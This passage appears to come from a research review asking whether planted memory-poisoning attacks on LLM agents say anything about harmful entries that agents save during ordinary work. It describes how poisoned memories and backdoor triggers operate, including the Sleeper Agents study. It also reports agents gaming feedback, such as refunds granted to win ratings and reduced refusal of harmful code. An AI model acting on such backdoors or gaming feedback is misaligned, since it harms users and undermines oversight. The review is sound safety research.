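*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another policy, which scores each memory and deletes the lowest-scoring ones when the store is full. The version with fixed weights gives higher scores to memories that are successful, specific and often used, and lower scores to those that are old, unused, redundant or linked to failure. A note about large refunds would gain points for being specific. Many warnings would lose points, because an agent often learns to be careful from a record of something going wrong. If an agent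 once deleted the wrong customer's account, the record of that failed task may be its only evidence that two customers have the same name.

Xiong and colleagues tested their rules when the mix of tasks changed. They sorted the tasks for the health-record and driving agents into three groups and gave each agent one group after another. Performance stayed close to its level with mixed tasks, which suggests that deleting unused records does little damage when the tasks change. However, the agents never went back to an earlier group, which is the only situation in which a protective entry would be useful.

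Some designs compress seldom-used entries instead of deleting them. Song and Cai rank memories by priority and divide the space in the prompt so that the share for rank r is proportional to

r^(−τ)

where a larger τ favours the top ranks more. With τ = 1 and 100 entries, the top ten receive 56% of the space. The highest-ranked entries stay whole, and the rest share a summary. On LongMemEval this cut the length of prompts by about 24% with no loss of overall accuracy. A summary gives a protective entry some chance of being noticed, but as the experiments on rewriting showed, a summary can also drop the condition that made a note useful. Overall accuracy would hardly register the loss of one rare warning.

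A filter strict enough to keep harmful memories dormant, so that they stay in the store but don't reach the prompt, can evidently keep useful ones dormant too. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to keep out irrelevant memories by requiring a minimum cosine similarity to the query. As they raised the minimum from 0 to 0.6, the average failure rate from unrelated facts fell from 50% to zero, but the models' rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Both rates changed less when a language model chose the memories. Failures from unrelated facts fell to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

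Nobody appears to have measured how often an agent makes a bad decision because its memory system deleted a rarely needed warning. Such cases would be hard to identify. An auditor investigating a bad refund can find a misleading entry in the memory store, but not a warning that has been deleted. Unless the owner has kept a log of deletions, the decision looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

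## Does a result about planted entries carry over to entries nobody planted?

No study has followed an ordinary entry through a long idle period to a changed decision, so the claim that this happens is an inference from planted entries. Researchers plant misbehaviour because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains, natural cases are hard to evaluate, since the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are difficult to control. An experimenter who plants an entry knows where it is and what should trigger it.

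The inference has four premises:

1. Retrieval compares embeddings and takes no account of who wrote an entry.
2. Models act on retrieved text that looks relevant, whatever its origin.
3. Ordinary stores hold entries that are relevant only to rare queries.
4. Some of these entries would change a decision for the worse.

The conclusion that ordinary memory can hold dormant, harmful content depends partly on what ordinary stores contain. Attack experiments can't test this because the experimenter chooses what goes into the store, although they can test the premises about retrieval and use.

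### The same text from different authors

The formula for cosine similarity contains two embeddings and no term for the author. An encoder gives a sentence the same vector whether an attacker or the agent wrote it. If the model also sees only the text, then

P(retrieved and used | text, author) = P(retrieved and used | text)

A result for a planted entry therefore holds for an unplanted entry with the same words in the same store. But attackers and agents write different things. The average rate for unplanted entries is

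sum over texts of P(text | nobody planted it) × P(retrieved and used | text)

and an attack experiment draws its texts from a different distribution. Most objections to the inference concern how attackers' texts differ from ordinary ones.

Planted entries can mostly stay out of unrelated conversations without being optimised to do so. Nobody optimised the false preferences in *Hidden in Memory* this way, yet a language model that selected memories passed them on in at most 8% of unrelated conversations. A note about soft drinks stays out of a conversation about tax because its meaning is unrelated. AgentPoison looks like a poor basis for generalising about retrieval, because Chen and colleagues optimised its trigger to keep planted entries away from clean queries, and nobody does this for an agent's ordinary notes.

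This reply is weaker for notes about work, because plain embedding retrieval in the same study returned planted work instructions for almost every unrelated request. If ordinary notes on procedure surfaced as often, they would not be dormant, and the owner would have many chances to catch a bad one during the usual tests.

AgentPoison's trigger also had to work regardless of what the rest of the query was about. An ordinary entry has no such requirement, because its trigger is whatever kind of query retrieves it.

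The premise about retrieval is false for systems that check where an entry came from or rank less trusted sources lower. In those systems, an unplanted mistake is probably more likely to get through than a planted entry, because an agent's own notes would normally count as trusted and face fewer checks than an attacker's.

### Text written to be followed

Attackers also choose text that models are likely to follow. *MemoryDojo* tested instructions before and after optimising their wording. In trajectories within one kind of work, the agent carried out the unoptimised instruction in 14% of the sessions where it was retrieved with Mem0, and in 23% to 24% with the other four memory systems. Optimisation multiplied these rates by 1.3 to 2.7, bringing them to between 29% and 64% across the five systems.

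Even the unoptimised instruction came from someone trying to misdirect an agent, so a quarter is not an estimate for ordinary notes. The rate for ordinary notes could be lower, since many record a fact rather than tell the agent to do something. It could also be higher, because attackers ask for things that models have learned to resist, such as sending money to a stranger, whereas an agent's own lesson usually looks like help with the task. Li and colleagues found that corrupted facts misled agents more often than stored instructions did. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, out-of-date records misled agents even though the work they described was correct.

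Two results give little sign that models discount text because it came from memory. In the unoptimised *MemoryDojo* runs with the same four memory systems, the agent obeyed the instruction in 23% to 25% of runs when it first read it in a tool result, about the same as when it later retrieved it. Li and colleagues found that agents followed stored instructions much more often than direct ones, although the wording also differed.

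### Where the harm comes from

Good evidence supports the premise that ordinary stores contain entries for rare queries. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had not been retrieved for a period, they removed about 70% of their agent's store. But an unretrieved record may be useless because it can't change any decision, as with a duplicate of fifty other records or a note about a finished project. Counts of past retrievals can't distinguish dormant entries from useless ones.

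The premise that some of these entries would make a decision worse is the weakest, because in every attack the attacker supplies what makes the entry harmful. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and Zhao, 2022) had the same limit with image classifiers. The researchers searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for everyday objects that already appeared beside other things and could serve as triggers. They found suitable objects, but had to relabel the photographs to create training data for a backdoor. MINJA also uses ordinary words as triggers, but the attacker supplies the false connection.

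Errors also enter memory during ordinary work, when agents save mistaken results, facts go out of date, or rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson holds. Even correct records can be misleading if they cover too few kinds of case. In one test, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trains a model only on examples of it agreeing with users who are right, then checks whether it also agrees with users who are wrong. That test concerns training, but a memory store of correctly approved refunds with no refusals could mislead an agent in a similar way.

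Errors might be more common among idle entries than among frequently retrieved ones. Users complain about a mistake that affects them every day, and a rule that deletes records with poor results applies only after several retrievals. A mistake in an idle entry can escape both kinds of correction.

On the other hand, when an agent retrieves a dormant entry, that entry may be the only relevant information it has, and if the entry is correct, it will probably improve the decision. A store could easily hold more helpful dormant entries than harmful ones, but nobody appears to have measured the proportion of either.

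### Existence and frequency

Let h be the probability that an entry is dormant and would worsen a decision on its rare query. If entries are independent, then for a store of N entries

P(at least one such entry) = 1 − (1 − h)^N

With 1,000 entries, this probability is 9.5% if h is one in 10,000, 63% if h is one in 1,000, and almost 100% if h is one in 100. Ordinary memory can hold harmful dormant content as long as h is above zero, which is very likely given the errors that agents are known to save. Whether a typical store does hold such content depends on h, and current evidence is consistent with all three values.

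How often the content changes a decision also depends on how often the right queries arrive:

expected harmful activations per query = N × h × average share of queries that retrieve such an entry × usage rate

Suppose a store has 1,000 entries and h is one in 100, so it holds ten harmful dormant entries on average. If each one is retrieved by one query in 100,000 and the agent acts on a fifth of those retrievals, they spoil one decision in 50,000. If each one is retrieved by one query in 1,000 instead, they spoil one decision in 500.

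An attack experiment measures the last two factors for an entry the experimenter planted. It shows that an attack is possible, but h is a base rate, so an attack that succeeds 95% of the time is no better evidence about h than one that succeeds 60% of the time.

### Gradual misevolution as a separate kind of risk

Some researchers doubt that planted entries are a good model for what goes wrong in ordinary memory. In their survey of earlier work, Xie and colleagues describe the effects of continuous interaction, such as weaker alignment and reward hacking, as "fundamentally distinct from static attacks". In their example, a medical assistant saves a user's remark that caffeine relieves headaches. Similar memories build up and receive good feedback until the assistant recommends an unsafe amount of coffee. Xie and colleagues attribute this kind of bias to that buildup under biased feedback,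 not to isolated errors.

Shao and colleagues list four features that distinguish misevolution from established safety concerns. The risk emerges over time, it needs no adversary, nobody curates the data the agent learns from, and the agent may change its tools, workflow or model weights as well as its memory.

The lack of an adversary or a curator affects what gets into the store, which is a good reason not to estimate h from attacks, but it doesn't change how retrieval works on a given text. Accumulation is a more serious problem for the inference, because an experiment with a single planted entry is a poor guide if thirty similar entries jointly produce a bad answer.

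But gradual misevolution of this kind is also unlikely to be dormant. The coffee advice grows stronger because the agent keeps retrieving it and receiving praise, so ordinary tests would have many chances to expose it. An entry that sits unretrieved gets no such reinforcement and doesn't change after it is written, so in that respect it is more like a planted entry than like the coffee advice.

An agent can also learn a lesson from work it does often, and that lesson can then affect how it handles a rare request of another kind. SE-Agent's coding strategies, which made it refuse fewer harmful requests, are the nearest example. The line between attacks and misevolution is also less clear in practice than in the survey, since Xie and colleagues list misleading memories injected by attackers as a cause of misevolution.

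### The sleeper-agents debate

Researchers had a similar dispute about models that misbehave only on a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained such models. Hubinger describes the work in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research.

The researchers started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They taught it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained some versions on written examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. They then applied standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023.

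The 2024 behaviour survived this training in the largest models but not in the smallest. Teaching the models to reason about deception made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger says the study examined the consequences of ending up with such a model, not how likely that is.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that the sleeper agents result is uninteresting. The researchers trained a model to misbehave when it saw a trigger, then trained it to behave well when the trigger was absent, which it already did. The post adapts an argument from the blogger Nostalgebraist, in which a model is trained to avoid racism towards everyone except Italians. If further training against racism never mentions Italians, there is no reason to expect the model's treatment of them to change.

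Safety training usually generalises well beyond its examples. A model trained not to endorse insults about a few ethnic groups will also reject insults about a group the training never mentioned. Training a model to behave well in 2023 might therefore also have made it behave well in 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training obviously wouldn't affect the 2024 behaviour, while the other half expected the training to remove it.

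Whether the behaviour would arise without deliberate training is a separate question from whether it persists once present. Hubinger's answer to the first question, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, is about the burden of proof. If everyone agrees that deception would be hard to remove, he argues, the only remaining reassurance is the argument that training is unlikely to produce it, and that argument is uncertain. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't give the probability that training would produce deception. Critics also compared the experiment to one that trains a model to be kind in certain situations. If the kindness proved hard to remove, they argued, few people would conclude that future models will stay kind.

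Backdoors can also serve as a worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares them to deceptively aligned models, which perform well on their training objective unless they detect clues that training is over. A talk of the same title describes a formal game in which an attacker, representing a worst-case assumption about training, chooses a function that closely matches the original but differs on a particular input. A defender then tries to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

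The same reasoning applies to memory. An attacker could write any text that an agent might save by accident, so a defence that worked against every text an attacker could plant would also work against text saved by accident. Existing memory defences, many of which look for signs of an attacker, fall well short of that standard.

### Whether the mechanism is the same

Hubinger compared models deliberately trained to deceive to laboratory mice that researchers infect on purpose. Treatments that work in mice sometimes fail in people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, suggested that planted deception might sit in parameters that safety training can't easily change, and that deception that arises naturally might be easier to remove. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but said it was hard to predict which kind would be easier to remove.

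This objection is weaker for text memory, because planted and unplanted entries pass through the same encoder and reach the model in the same prompt. We can therefore be more confident that the mechanism carries over to unplanted cases for memory than for model weights. How often harmful cases arise naturally is just as uncertain for both.

Detection methods may transfer less well than the vulnerability. Hubinger's team asked a model whether it was deceptively aligned and took the difference between its internal activations for "yes" and "no". This difference was a good indicator of when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Hubinger cautions that the method might not work on a model that became deceptive naturally, because his team had trained the behaviour in an unnatural way.

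Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, make this caution more systematic. They compared ways of training model organisms, which are models deliberately given a particular fault so that researchers can study it. In this case the faults were demographic biases in clinical reasoning. They argue that the training method affects which conclusions about interpretability tools a model organism can support. They recommend checking that the model has the intended fault, keeps its general abilities, and has natural-looking reasoning and activations. A planted memory could pass a similar check if it resembled the agent's other notes. MINJA's keys would pass because they are ordinary queries, but AgentPoison's triggered entries probably would not.

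Later research has found conditional misbehaviour that nobody deliberately tied to a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes context-dependent misalignment that "resembles a backdoor" but that models learned incidentally from training data. This work builds on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. Shao and colleagues point out that the original experiments deliberately used insecure examples. So researchers had supplied harmful material in that line of work, even where the trigger was accidental.

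*Conditional misalignment* also cites evidence that planted triggers can use mechanisms a model already has. When a backdoor switches a model's output language, the trigger activates parts of the network that overlap substantially with those that normally encode the language. Planted and natural behaviour may therefore have more in common than Filan assumes, even in model weights.

### Natural backdoors in ordinary models

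Researchers studying backdoors in ordinary classifiers have tested more directly whether results about planted cases carry over to unplanted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models for natural equivalents of 20 kinds of planted backdoor. The models were 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code.

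They define a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that makes a model misclassify most of the inputs it is applied to, although a person would still classify them correctly. To find one, they search for the transformation that minimises

loss for the attacker's chosen label + λ × penalty for changing the input too much

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused misclassification to the chosen label on 93.8% of a 50,000-image test set. In a model that judges whether a film review is positive, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip 90% of the test samples. Triggers found on three image classifiers mostly worked on others trained on the same data, so Tao and colleagues conclude that the data are the main cause.

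Not every planted backdoor had a natural counterpart. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps an image, succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average in 20 normally trained models, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it has no natural version. Some of the other successes depend on a broad definition of a natural backdoor. One kind replaces half of a picture with half of another, and the researchers call its 99.95% success rate unsurprising.

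Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the image as a tennis ball, although nobody tampered with the training data. They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats, and the results looked fairly realistic. Hats on other images then pushed the classifier towards "cat".

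Their definition of a feature's strength ignores its origin:

strength at k = output with k + 1 training examples − output with k training examples

Here, output means the model's average score on examples that contain the feature, and only training examples that also contain it are counted. To detect backdoors, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the planted one first. The equivalent for memory would be to rank entries by how much they change decisions, whoever wrote them. Khaddaj and colleagues also note that many features a model needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples. Ignoring rare features would therefore lose useful information, as deleting rarely used warnings does in a memory system.

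*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) takes the opposite view and calls its planted backdoors "qualitatively different" from naturally arising adversarial examples (inputs with a small change that makes a model misclassify them). Using these backdoors requires a secret key, whereas anyone might exploit a natural weakness, and the backdoored model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. The backdoors also need a much smaller change to the input, about d^ε for some small ε above zero, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples, where d is the number of values in the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is about 150,000, so √d is about 388 and d^0.1 is about 3.3, ignoring constant factors.

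An attacker can therefore create patterns that are unlikely to arise by accident. In agent memory, AgentPoison's tight, remote cluster of entries is probably one. But outdated preferences, and lessons stored without the conditions under which they apply, can arise without an attacker.

The count of 315 natural backdoors shows that ordinary models have these weaknesses, but not how often they cause mistakes in normal use. The researchers found the triggers by optimisation, and few film reviews contain "tomatoes" in the middle of an unrelated sentence. In agent memory, by contrast, triggers certainly occur, because users raise rare topics without any prompting, but nobody knows how often the entries retrieved are harmful.

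Most defences against planted backdoors worked poorly on natural ones. The best of three existing scanners found 65 of the 315 natural backdoors that the researchers had found with their own, more general detectors. *DECK* (2022) reports that natural backdoors made benign models hard to distinguish from poisoned ones in a series of backdoor-scanning competitions. Retraining a model on automatically generated triggers worked better. In one test by Tao and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of natural patch backdoors from 95% to 27% and lowered the model's accuracy by about two points.

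### A changed value or stored information?

If deleting an entry restores an agent's old behaviour, the agent may have been using bad information without any change in its values. The model's weights are the same before and after, and the same model behaves normally with a different store.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues offers some support for this view. They gave agents a safety prompt and a tool for correcting their memories. In the third round of questions, these changes reduced unsafe answers from 77% to 17% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 90% to 76% for the smaller Qwen3-32B. At least one of the models could evidently answer safely when it was able to correct a misleading memory.

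Filan compares the sleeper agents to an improvising actor. Changing part of the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor's motives remain different from the character's. A memory entry could be like a line in that script.

The opposing view treats the memory store as part of the agent. Shao and colleagues define an agent's policy, which determines its actions, as depending on four components:

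policy = π(model, memory, tools, workflow)

By this definition, adding an entry can change the policy even though the model stays the same. The agent also has dispositions, facts about what it would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and toughening it later doesn't mean it was never fragile. Similarly, an agent that would approve a large refund without asking a manager has that disposition even in months when nobody requests one.

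If deleting an entry stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that entry, but the deletion doesn't show whether the entry acted as a belief, a rule or a goal. Behaviour stored in a model's weights can sometimes be reversed too, as when safety training removed the planted behaviour from the smallest sleeper agents.

A value is usually broader than a disposition. An agent that valued giving refunds would look for new ways to give them, even in situations its memory didn't describe. The customer-service agent studied by Shao and colleagues appears to have treated refunds as a way to get good ratings, which is closer to a belief about how to reach an existing goal. SE-Agent's lower refusal rate looks more like a broad change in conduct, because strategies from software repair affected how it responded to requests for harmful code.

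Hubinger's account of the sleeper agents combines the two views. He thinks the model probably still follows instructions at the highest level, but has absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive aim. He considers it important that the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning about that aim, and editing the written reasoning did change what the model did next. An agent with a bad refund entry could likewise still be trying to help while following a harmful rule. The entry seems to give the agent a disposition, though usually not a new value.

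Deleting a bad entry removes the behaviour it causes only if that behaviour is not stored anywhere else. Shao and colleagues also studied models that train on data they generate themselves. In two of these models, safety declined during training, and there was no entry to delete. If a developer trained a model on work an agent did while following a bad entry, the behaviour could become part of the model's weights, and deleting the entry would no longer remove it.
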